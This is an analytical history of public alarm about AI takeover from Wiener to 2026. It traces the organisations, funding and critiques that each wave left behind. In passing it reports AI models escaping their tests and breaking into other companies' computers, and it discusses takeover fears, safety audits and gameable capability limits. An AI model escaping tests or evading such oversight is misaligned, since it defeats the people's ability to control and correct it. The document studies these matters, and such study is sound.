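The next day OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information, which the three disputed. The Associated Press reports that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and that he considered talking to METR part of his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking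 out.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. According to The Next Web, they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster development. People could accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy whether or not they believed in the danger, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many feared a takeover.

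The forecasters had meanwhile become more alarmed. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", in which all of them expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Earlier, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is the first step in the 2025 story. One laboratory is limited evidence for a forecast about the world, though an intelligence explosion could begin in a single laboratory.

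Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a rival view, "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", the same day. They rejected both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of things as they are. They expected AI to keep improving quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations could change. They also saw a "growing chasm" between what AI could do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They took the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it would end in superintelligence, and wanted governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

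The two groups disagree most about whether the outside world can slow AI down. The three are right that a hospital or a court will take years to change how it works. But the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* happens inside a single company that is eager to use every new system immediately. The chasm is a better objection to that story, since deciding which research is worth doing is an open-ended task. If AI stays poor at it, the pace of research will still depend on people, even inside the company.

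On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested setting the limits in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and an offer to work together, but he thought the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. A laboratory could also stay within the limit by using more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting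 text.

Amodei's request for auditors was the first to get a deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that six companies would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from 1 January 2026, but it did not become law. Under the new arrangement, the companies choose and pay the auditors themselves.

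## What each wave left behind in ideas, organisations and money

The audits that six companies promised in December 2026 may outlast the present alarm, or the companies may drop them once newspapers lose interest. Most earlier episodes are old enough to judge, and the same three tests apply to each: whether people still cited its main idea ten years later, whether an organisation that began during it or just before was still working after ten years, and whether money for the subject continued once coverage fell.

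| Episode | Idea still cited after ten years? | Organisation still working after ten years? | Money after coverage fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's warnings, 1949–1964 | Barely | None founded | None |
| Good's monograph, 1965 | Barely | None founded | None |
| Lake Como meeting, 1972 | Only by Michie | None founded | None, despite appeals |
| Vinge and Joy, 1993–2001 | Yes | None founded | None |
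| First organisations, 2000–2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Superintelligence* and the open letter, 2014–2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letters and summit, 2023 | Too recent | Too recent | Yes, so far |
| Resignations, 2026 | Too recent | Too recent | Too recent |

The answers about ideas are the least certain because nobody has counted citations for most of these works. "Barely" means only one or two examples are known. Arthur Samuel was still disputing Wiener's arguments in 1981, and Julius Lukasiewicz echoed Good's monograph in 1974.

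Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-founders started the Singularity Institute four months after Bill Joy's article came out, but independently of him, so the table counts it under the next episode. If the table counted it under Joy's wave instead, that wave would pass the test about organisations, and therefore all three tests. The test about money fits the years from 2000 to 2013 badly, because there was so little coverage that it could hardly fall.

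Even allowing for this, the episodes before 2000 left at most an idea. The two later episodes old enough to judge also left organisations and growing funding.

### How two arguments travelled

Wiener argued in 1960 that a machine would pursue the purpose people gave it, which might not be the one they wanted. Over the next half-century, other people mostly reinvented this argument without mentioning him. Timelines lists two early cases. In Pamela McCorduck's book *Machines Who Think* (1979), the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described how hard it would be to match the goals of very intelligent machines to human ones. In 1987 Mitchell Waldrop wrote in *AI Magazine* that such machines would have built-in values "whether their programmers consciously intend them to or not". He called for a theory of machine ethics in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

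In 2013, the LessWrong contributor Jonah Sinick noticed how much Wiener had anticipated in his 1960 article. Sinick's surprise suggests that Yudkowsky's circle had reached Wiener's conclusion independently. Stuart Russell then did the most to credit Wiener. He and Allan Dafoe named Wiener in their 2016 reply to Oren Etzioni, and Russell quoted Wiener's warning again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

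Wiener told people to make sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they wanted. Russell thinks they can never be sure, so his group at Berkeley built uncertainty about that purpose into the machine.

Good's argument about self-improving machines spread faster, and usually with his name attached. Donald Michie put the 1965 monograph on the reading list for Lake Como in 1972, and Lukasiewicz echoed it in 1974. After a long gap, Vernor Vinge quoted its central paragraph in 1993, and from then on the argument was never out of use for long. The Singularity Institute planned to build a self-improving "seed AI" in 2001. The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument at the start of a long journal article in 2010, and Nick Bostrom quoted Good in *Superintelligence* in 2014. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, presents a dated scenario of the intelligence explosion Good described.

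These gaps measure how long people took to credit an idea, which isn't quite the same as how long it took to have an effect. Anyone who worried about paperclip machines in 2003 was using Wiener's argument, whether or not they had heard of him. But citing an argument takes little effort, and nobody worked full-time on either argument until 2000.

### What became of the older organisations

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford began in 2005 with three years of funding and lasted until 2024. Sandberg (2024), a former researcher there, wrote what he called an epitaph for it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. In its early years the institute employed only three researchers besides Bostrom. They spent much of their time on the ethics of improving human abilities, partly because the European Union was funding a project on it. AI became a main topic only around 2011.

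Until 2016 about 60% of the institute's money came from an Oxford school endowed by the technology writer James Martin. Another 20% came from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted help with its catastrophe models, and the rest from private donors. The success of *Superintelligence* changed this. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Just before the pandemic the institute had around 40 staff and no room for more desks.

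The institute then closed while it still had money and public interest in its subject was higher than ever. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring, and many of its researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute shut on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He says the institute once had to read and write 308 emails to access a small grant that both the donor and the university had already approved. Because of the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity for hiring, much of the £13.3 million was never spent.

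Sandberg admits his account isn't impartial, and Oxford has offered no competing one. In its statement, reprinted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university thanks the researchers and calls the decision difficult but gives no reason for it. The freeze on fundraising rules out the simplest explanation, that the donors had lost interest.

Much of the institute's work continued elsewhere. Its largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By 2025 the centre had about 40 staff, as many as the whole institute at its peak.

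The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, survived by changing what it does. Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In January 2024 its new chief executive announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (Bourgon 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). This was because MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had listened more willingly in 2023 than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

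The wave of 2023 redirected MIRI, which had started 23 years earlier. One member of staff objected, in the same post, that research was what MIRI did best, and that technical arguments aimed at laboratories and government scientists would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. An outside commenter predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would put people off technical work.

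According to MIRI's *Financial Statements*, research spending fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. Advertising alone rose from $250 to more than $350,000 in the year Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but this is hard to check.

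In December 2025, three months after the book became a bestseller, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and fell short of its $6 million goal. It later reported receiving $1.8 million, mainly from small donors, and another $1.6 million in matching funds. People who had funded its mathematical research may not have wanted to fund publicity, or donors may have seen that MIRI had about $10 million in reserve and given elsewhere.

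The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge is still open. The Future of Life Institute recommends $1 million for the centre in its grant record, *University of Cambridge*, and says that its support allowed the centre to hire a director for five years from July 2023. By May 2026 the centre had another new director, S. M. Amadae, who was helping to launch a course on nuclear weapons, according to the University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* news page. The centre's broad remit may have made it less dependent on interest in AI. By one estimate, only about three of its staff work on AI safety.

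The main organisations from the 2015 wave, including the Future of Life Institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley, are also at least ten years old. OpenAI turned ten in December 2025. It still employs safety researchers, but it has become one of the companies whose products worry the other organisations, so only a generous reading would count it as a success of that wave.

### How much money, and by whose count

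Nobody has published a continuous series of figures for AI safety spending. The best early figures come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), which adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. Farquhar left out mainstream computer science on related problems, such as checking that software behaves as intended, and tried to count money when it was spent.

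*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, last updated January 2025) used a similar definition but counted grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a directory for people seeking or giving money, has rough figures for 2025 and forecasts for 2026. Its totals in the table below are sums of the amounts listed for each funder.

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
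| 2010 | $0.6 million | The Singularity Institute's spending only | Tax filing |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, almost all by MIRI and the Oxford institute | Farquhar |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Spending by all groups he identified | Farquhar |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same, more than 50 organisations | Farquhar |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, a forecast | Farquhar |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Grants from three large funders | McAleese |
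| 2024 | $111 million | Grants from all funders he identified | McAleese |
| 2025 | About $550 million | Grants, on a broader definition | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Expected grants, on the same definition | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |

For the years before 2010, there are only scattered pieces of funding data, such as the $10,000 appeal of 2004. The whole field probably spent well under $1 million a year for most of the 2000s.

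The fivefold jump from 2024 to 2025 is largely due to a change in what was counted. McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million to AI safety in 2024. The bulletin's figure for 2025 is $400 million, but that includes every public grant from two of the organisation's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Some money also appears twice, because funders give to one another. Funding also grew. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total.

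The forecast for 2026 is even less certain. The $350 million for Longview comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year, and the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on the $130 million it had announced so far.

MIRI's own accounts cover only one organisation, so the problem of definitions does not arise. MIRI spent $0.7 million in 2013, between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in every year from 2019 to 2024, and $7.7 million in 2025. Most of the increase came before ChatGPT, and spending stayed high while the public hardly discussed takeover. This is good evidence that money outlasted the attention of 2014 to 2017.

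The evidence after 2023 is more mixed. Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023 and about $81 million in 2024. Their giving didn't fall after the political reversal, but it also didn't rise sharply right after the letters and the Bletchley summit in 2023.

### A few rich donors

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets nearly all its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI risk a priority in 2016, the year after the open letter, and kept funding work on it through the lull. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and each year's $10 million was about as large as Farquhar's forecast for the whole field. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start a centre on security and new technology at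 Georgetown University.

In 2024 Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the grants that McAleese counted, and Tallinn's fund supplied another 12%. The field depended more on Moskovitz and Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main funders, than these shares show, because Open Philanthropy also gave money through other grantmakers. It supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and paid $5 million towards an American government programme of research grants on AI safety.

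A surprising amount of the other funding depended on cryptocurrency. People who got rich from it in 2017 gave to MIRI, and a rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum helped increase Tallinn's grants to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up the FTX Future Fund, which quickly became one of the field's largest donors. McAleese estimates that it gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August, roughly as much as Tallinn's fund gave in all of 2023. Elsewhere he estimates that the FTX fund gave $20 million up to June.

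FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the fund closed. Many groups that had received its money after early August had to return it. A court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He and his colleagues had also led a very large investment in Anthropic. The bankruptcy affected Anthropic much less than it affected charities that had hired people on the strength of a promised grant, because FTX had bought shares in Anthropic that its creditors could sell to somebody else.

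By 2026 more donors had appeared, and Coefficient's share of expected grants had fallen to a little over half. Researchers can now combine grants from several funders. The research group FAR.AI, for example, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that Coefficient, Tallinn's fund, Schmidt Sciences and others had promised it more than $30 million in 2025. That is nearly three times Farquhar's forecast for the entire field in 2017.

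The OpenAI Foundation, one source of the new money, owns a large stake in OpenAI. The amount it can spend on safety therefore rises and falls with the value of the company, which safety research might slow down.

### Inside the companies

The figures from 2023 onwards leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated this spending by multiplying the number of safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller firm Conjecture by an average salary, then doubling that to cover offices, computing and other costs. His estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

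McAleese based his doubling of wages on figures from non-profits. MIRI's total costs had been 1.6 times its wages, and those of Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models, 3.3 times. A large company can give its researchers far more computing power than either, so the true figure was probably higher, as McAleese suspected. His figure is certainly out of date, since the companies have grown enormously. The grant totals also leave out government institutes, such as Britain's.

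According to Farquhar, MIRI was the largest technical research group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. The best count for later years is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| Year | Technical research | Policy, advocacy and other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

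Policy and advocacy grew much faster than technical research, and dozens of these groups each had enough people to staff Michie's two-year study. The numbers are approximate because McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool, visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. He also listed Apart Research twice in the technical table, with 10 staff and then 40. A researcher who read the analysis pointed out a larger problem, that McAleese mostly counted people at self-described AI safety organisations and so missed many academics who do the same work in ordinary university departments. The real total is therefore probably higher.

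Safety funding is tiny compared with the money spent on building AI. AI Impacts put investment in AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, roughly 760 times Farquhar's estimate of global safety spending. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about $250 billion in 2024, more than 2,000 times McAleese's total for that year. The 2024 investment figure also includes acquisitions, so the comparison exaggerates the change. Even so, safety funding very probably fell further behind investment in AI over those eight years, although it grew about seventeenfold.

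## Why attention rose and fell, and why some waves left more behind

Funding for AI safety kept growing between 2016 and 2024, while public attention to machine takeover fell, surged and fell again. The causes of public attention therefore probably do not fully explain what remains after it fades. Social scientists have studied why attention to other public problems rises and falls and what it leaves behind, and two of their models are useful here.

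Anthony Downs based his issue-attention cycle on the environment. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists its five stages. In the first, the "pre-problem" stage, the danger exists but the public takes little notice. In the second, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", people suddenly see the danger and expect to solve it. In the third they realise how much a solution would cost, and in the fourth their interest gradually declines. By the fifth, the "post-problem" stage, most people have moved on, but the institutions created during the second stage remain. Downs thought a problem would still get more attention at this stage, on average, than before its discovery.

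To test that last claim, Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In policy areas that peaked in the middle of the period, they found on average 66% more activity after the peak decade than before it. But the areas varied widely by their counts, with defence and welfare much busier after their peaks and transport and housing quieter, once one allows for the unequal length of the periods.

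The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed a different model in 1988, in which public attention is scarce and problems compete for it in "arenas" such as newspapers and legislatures. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", so one problem usually gains space at the expense of another. A problem without fresh drama loses its place, however serious it is.

*Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) gives a good example of competing news limiting press coverage. In September 2000, campaigners found that taco shells on sale in the United States contained StarLink, a genetically modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Companies recalled millions of boxes. Press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record but still modest level, partly because reporters were busy with a close presidential election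 and then the disputed vote count in Florida.

### The 2023 wave in five stages

Downs's early stages fit the wave of 2023 fairly well. In the lull before it, a few hundred specialists worked on AI safety and most other people ignored the risk of takeover. The alarm came in the spring, with the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation. People were euphoric about the technology, but euphoria about solving the problem is harder to find. Even many signers of the pause letter didn't expect a pause.

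The argument about costs came in 2024, when opponents of California's SB 1047 said it would hold back a valuable industry. Peters and Hogwood complained that Downs never made clear whether this stage comes before or after governments act. They thought the order mattered because existing programmes don't vanish when people notice the costs. The 2023 wave supports their view. Britain and the United States had set up their safety institutes before the argument about costs became serious, and both survived it under new names, while SB 1047 came up during the argument and failed.

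The new names also fit this pattern. Peters and Hogwood found that after an initial burst of new organisations, governments mostly replace old ones with others that have similar tasks. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Downs also noticed that parts of a fading problem may become attached to a rising one, as catastrophic misuse of AI became attached to national security in 2025.

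Downs's fourth stage, a gradual decline in public interest, fits badly because politicians changed course abruptly and the public barely followed them. Concern in YouGov's polls dipped but had mostly recovered by June 2025. Hilgartner and Bosk's model fits better because it allows a subject to lose its place in one arena and keep it in another. Nisbet and Huge add that coverage tends to fall when decisions move from legislatures to technical agencies, where few people take part and little happens in public. After the Bletchley summit, much of the official work on AI risk consisted of experts testing models under voluntary agreements, which gave reporters little to write about.

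The post-problem stage did not last either. Less than two years after J. D. Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris, Jacob Coxon's resignation set off a larger wave of attention than the one in 2023. Downs expected old problems to regain attention now and then, but his model does not explain why a later wave would be larger, because it describes changes in the public's mood and leaves out changes in the problem. Smog changed little between 1970 and 1972, but by 2026 AI models could break into other companies' computers.

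### Five explanations

Neither model was designed to explain why some waves leave organisations and money behind. The table compares five possible explanations with the eight episodes. Many entries are judgements, and "no evidence" may only mean that nobody has looked.

| Episode | Visible jump in AI ability? | Famous speakers? | Researchers afraid for their funding? | Organisation already in place? | Donors paying between waves? |
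|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's warnings, 1949–1964 | Slight | Yes | No evidence | No | No |
| Good's monograph, 1965 | No | Among specialists | No evidence | No | No |
| Lake Como meeting, 1972 | No | Among specialists | Possibly | No | No |
| Vinge and Joy, 1993–2001 | Only in chess | Yes | No evidence | Only for nanotechnology | No |
| First organisations, 2000–2013 | No | Few | No evidence | No | Yes |
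| *Superintelligence* and the open letter, 2014–2017 | Yes | Yes | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Letters and summit, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Resignations, 2026 | Yes | Some | No evidence | Yes | Too recent |

**Visible jumps in ability** best explain the timing of the recent waves. Neural networks began to caption photographs in 2014, ChatGPT appeared a few months before the letters of 2023, and models escaped from their tests in the summer before Coxon resigned. But the expert systems of the 1980s were also a visible advance, and no wave of fear about takeover followed. According to Muehlhauser, the chemical company DuPont alone had 100 of them in use and 500 in development, and nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group. Conversely, Bill Joy's article of 2000 drew a large audience when robots could do very little.

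A narrower version of the explanation fits these counterexamples better. People may become alarmed when a machine appears capable of almost anything and they can try it themselves or read about damage it has done. This would explain why ChatGPT frightened more people than AlphaGo, which only played Go, or GPT-3, which most people couldn't use. It would also match the history of global warming, which scientists had been warning about for years before the heat and drought of 1988 made the American public take notice. But this version was narrowed after the results were known, so its fit with them is weak evidence that it is correct.

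How a machine appears also affects attention, separately from what it can do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that reactions to AI depend on how people interpret it, and compares them to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. He is writing about future AI, but his point also fits 1970, when readers of *Life* read about an alarming robot that in reality could barely navigate a corridor.

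**The standing of the speakers** explains the size of some audiences but very little of what lasted. Norbert Wiener was famous, but neither he nor Joy left an organisation. The Singularity Institute started with an unknown researcher and is still open. Coxon was hardly known outside his field until the evening he resigned. Fame probably counted for more in 2023, when Hinton and the heads of the leading laboratories made it hard for ministers to dismiss the subject, although ChatGPT had already got the ministers' attention.

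**Researchers' fear for their funding** partly explains the caution at Lake Como, according to Powell. No other episode clearly supports this explanation, and Donald Michie's behaviour counts against it even in 1972. Money can also have the opposite effect, as in 2015, when Elon Musk's grants gave researchers a reason to take up AI safety. The explanation applies only to researchers, so it can't account for what newspapers printed or what the public read.

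**An existing organisation** could make a burst of interest last. In 1972 Michie had to assemble his group from people with other jobs, and it fell apart once they lost interest. The Future of Life Institute already existed when Musk donated, and it distributed his money within months. Joy's case is stronger evidence, because he warned about robots and nanotechnology together, and the discussion moved to nanotechnology, which had an organisation, the Foresight Institute.

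This explanation has two problems. Organisations cause waves as well as benefit from them. For example, the Future of Life Institute wrote the letters of 2015 and 2023. The explanation is also partly circular. If one measure of what a wave left behind is whether organisations survived, waves that began with organisations already in place are more likely to score well. The years from 2000 to 2013 are the fairest test, because the field had no organisations when they began.

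In those years the decisive help came from **donors willing to fund work through a lull**. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute when newspapers rarely mentioned its subject, whereas Michie couldn't raise £4,000. Tallinn also gave during the next lull. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million that originally came from him, and it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. This explanation fits the survival of organisations best of the five. But donors need someone to fund, and few people before Yudkowsky were prepared to work on takeover full-time.

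### How other small fields grew

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for similar patterns in other fields. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how to build up research on AI risk, and he chose cases partly because they resembled that field in 2016. He found that obvious methods, such as funding conferences, fellowships and research centres, often work. That finding is convenient for a grantmaker, but he also included fields where donors had little success, and he warned that most of his impressions were rough.

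Bioethics is Muehlhauser's most detailed case. American doctors showed little interest in the ethical questions that heart transplants and research scandals raised in the 1960s, so philosophers and theologians took them up. Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s. When courts and government commissions began to need experts, the bioethicists were ready. The share of medical schools requiring a course in medical ethics rose from none of the 94 that answered a survey in 1972 to 84% by 1984.

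One of those funders, the Rockefeller Foundation, also hosted Michie's meeting at a villa for a few days, but it gave the Hastings Center, the first major institute for bioethics, money to hire staff. The comparison is a little unfair to the foundation, since Michie had asked for a meeting, his colleagues did not want to become full-time experts on takeover, and bioethicists could point to actual patients.

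Neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, took longer. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to discuss its ideas, and their successors spent decades persuading academics and journalists. When inflation and stagnation discredited the usual economic policies in the 1970s, they had an alternative ready. Muehlhauser suspects that the movement succeeded mainly because its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who then promoted them. If he's right, its history is weaker support for funding a cause through a lull than it first appears. The environmental and animal-protection movements succeeded with many small donors, so movements don't always need patient, rich donors.

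Philanthropists aren't always enough, either. They have helped to keep cryonics going since the 1960s, but only about 250 people had been frozen in the hope of later revival when Muehlhauser wrote. He suggests that cryonicists hurt their prospects by courting the public before they had done much technical work, and by belittling the scientists closest to their subject. By one cryonicist's account, those scientists changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser allows that the field may have grown slowly simply because revival seems infeasible.

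The Singularity Institute made some of the same mistakes. It ran summits and a popular forum for years before it published much research, and AI researchers left it off their 2009 panel on the long-term future. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that such researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by working outside universities, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The gap between safety researchers and the wider AI field narrowed in 2015 and 2016, with the Puerto Rico conference and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Muehlhauser's cases suggest that narrowing this gap mattered as much as Musk's money.

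### The warning about nanotechnology

Eric Drexler's molecular nanotechnology is the closest parallel to the fear of machine takeover. From the mid-1980s, Drexler described tiny "assemblers" that would build almost anything atom by atom, and people worried that these might copy themselves out of control. The subject had support from donors and the Foresight Institute, and Joy's article drew attention to it in 2000. The American government then began to spend heavily on nanotechnology, but it largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

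The word "nanotechnology" came to cover nearly any work at the scale of molecules. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* says that no scientific field had ever "faced such intense scrutiny so prematurely". Ethicists were debating machines that might be impossible to build, while the nanotechnology in shops consisted of new coatings and fibres. The term "AI safety" has broadened similarly, and many papers under that label have nothing to do with takeover.

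Nanotechnology had a famous speaker, an organisation and donors, but the warning about runaway assemblers still faded. The obvious difference is that nobody built an assembler, whereas AI kept improving. Donors and organisations can apparently sustain a warning for decades, but few other people will join them until the technology advances. On this view, AI safety might have stayed about as small as cryonics if neural networks had stopped improving in 2013.

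### Who decided what the problem was

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give a more critical account of the same donors and organisations in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many members come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many also accept longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

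Ahmed and colleagues describe four ways in which the community sustains itself: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The student's idea of the problem can spread through the industry this way without anyone planning it. Grants from the FTX Future Fund sped up this spread in 2022. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Ahmed told a workshop at Stanford that the shared ideology had made the field's growth enviably effective. She and Muehlhauser would probably agree about how the field grew but disagree about whether to celebrate its growth.

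In the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres make the harsher charge that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be traced to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly. They call the supporters' beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, Gebru's institute, offers this history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

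The history is partly correct, since Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about superintelligence on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that even opponents share. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, for example, both expect AI to transform the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance the human body.

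Brennan also argues that the real dispute is about facts. Anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody within thirty years has reason to worry, whatever they believe about the distant future. The earlier episodes support this reply and show that a few donors didn't invent the problem. Wiener and I. J. Good published their arguments decades before effective altruism existed, and Hinton changed his mind because of how neural networks learn.

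They could still decide which version of it people worked on. Michie's group worried in 1972 about cities that would come to depend on systems nobody understood, but the first organisations concentrated on a single superintelligent machine. *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) called the field's technical agenda inadequate and noted that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with present harms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but think abstract talk of superintelligence weakens AI governance. Brennan's reply doesn't address this complaint, because two people can agree that a danger is real and still disagree about which research would reduce it.

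It is hard to tell how much the donors' beliefs shaped the research, since nobody can see what they would have funded with different beliefs. Farquhar's figures suggest that there was hardly any other money before 2015, so without these donors there may have been no research at all. The field has many more donors now, but the largest still work closely together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists several of its 2026 grants under both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, so researchers whose view of the problem appeals to neither have fewer places to apply.

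The companies may have more influence than either man. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, written for Tech Policy Press by the editors of the *First Monday* issue that carried both critiques, blames "a small cohort of industrialists" for limiting what computer scientists can say in their own journals. Companies employ many of the researchers and own the most capable models, which no charity can offer.

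### Eight cases and five causes

Eight episodes are too few to separate five causes, especially when the causes occur together. The waves of 2014 and 2023 had visible progress, famous speakers, organisations and donors, while the first three episodes had no organisation and no lasting donor. Those five cases can't show whether donors kept organisations alive or good organisations attracted donors. Only the years from 2000 to 2013 depart from this pattern, and the evidence from them covers only a handful of organisations.

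Hindsight also affected the choice of episodes. A historian of AI writing in 2005 could reasonably have left out the Singularity Institute, which matters here mainly because of what happened later. Someone else might count AlphaGo or the films of the early 1980s as episodes and get a different table.

Efforts that lasted are much better documented than those that failed. MIRI's accounts and newsletters are online, but Michie's failed attempts to hold a second meeting came to light only because Powell searched the archives half a century later. Other people may have tried to start the association that Good proposed in 1970 without leaving any record. If so, there were more willing founders than we know of, and money was even scarcer relative to their number.

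*Public Ideas*, a sociological study, followed seven well-known ideas for ten years each, including "bowling alone" and the "clash of civilizations". It declined to explain why some ideas succeed with the public and others don't, calling this "exceptionally difficult". This report covers slightly more episodes than the study had cases, but with less complete records.

The wave of 2026 will be a cleaner test of whether long-term funding sustains the field, because nobody yet knows how the wave will end. It began with dozens of organisations and several large donors in place. If those organisations shrink as soon as newspaper coverage falls, then long-term funding mattered less than the earlier episodes suggest, and the field had mostly been growing because AI was.
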